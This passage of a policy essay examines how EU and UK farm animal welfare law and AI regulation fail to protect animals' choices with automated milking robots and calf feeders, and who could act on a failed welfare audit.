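Farm animal law mostly treats machines as equipment that might break down. The EU's general directive on farm animals, 98/58/EC, requires someone to inspect animals at least once a day if their welfare depends on frequent human attention. Automated equipment essential to their health must be inspected just as often. Farmers must also record medical treatments and deaths. England's Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007 contain the same duties. Neither text requires a farm to record the visits its milking robot refused or the cows that people had to fetch.

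The EU's calf directive, 2008/119/EC, requires that calves be fed at least twice a day. Calves in groups must normally be able to eat at the same time, but those on automatic feeders are exempt. A feeder could therefore meet both rules even if it turned a hungry calf away twenty times a day.

The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, comes closer to protecting choice. It requires anyone responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including its need to show normal behaviour patterns. An inspector could use this duty against a farmer whose cows can hardly lie down in their barn, but it protects behaviour that is normal for cows rather than a particular cow's choice on a given day.

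AI law adds little. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with risks to people, and its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring and policing but not the care of animals. In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the code lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk but doesn't require any particular test. They suggest their own benchmark as a test for developers to use, and say that a score well below 100% should count as evidence of risk. That standard seems too strict as long as nobody knows how human travel agents would score.

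Most other guidelines on AI ethics hardly mention animals. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 survey of the field, cites two reviews that found this, one covering 73 statements of AI principles. It also reports that Anthropic is the only leading AI laboratory whose published rules for its models mention animal welfare, but that this mention hasn't led to a systematic policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but according to the survey, the Model Spec doesn't formally acknowledge animals' interests.

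Ethicists disagree about how much such rules should demand. The survey describes a proposal by Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer for "basic alignment", under which AI systems should at least avoid unnecessary harm to animals when they can do so at low cost. Coghlan and Parker replied that this is sometimes too weak, particularly for AI used in farming. They are right about the milk feeder, because an extra litre for every hungry calf is a real expense. Under a low-cost rule, how much the calves' hunger counted would depend on the farm's finances.

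### Who could act on a failed audit

Inspectors in England can already act if an audit uncovers suffering or an unmet need. They can serve an improvement notice, which tells the farmer what to change and by when, and the courts can ban people from keeping animals. But if the audit shows only that cows tolerate the robot for its feed, the farm probably hasn't broken any animal welfare law.

A misleading advertisement might be easier to challenge. If a brand tells shoppers that its cows choose when to be milked, but most of the cows stop coming when the same feed is available elsewhere, the claim could mislead consumers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for misleading claims. The regulator would be acting to protect shoppers, but the brand would have a reason to change the barn or drop the claim.

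The company that buys the milk can act fastest, because it can make the audit a condition of its contracts. But it may also have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. *Arla launches probe into dairy welfare allegations* (Case, 2026) reports that the dairy company Arla opened an urgent investigation in November 2026, after undercover footage led to allegations of widespread welfare breaches on farms that supply it. Arla is a cooperative owned by the farmers who supply it. A buyer owned by its suppliers could pay for the audit, but someone else should choose the auditor and publish the results.
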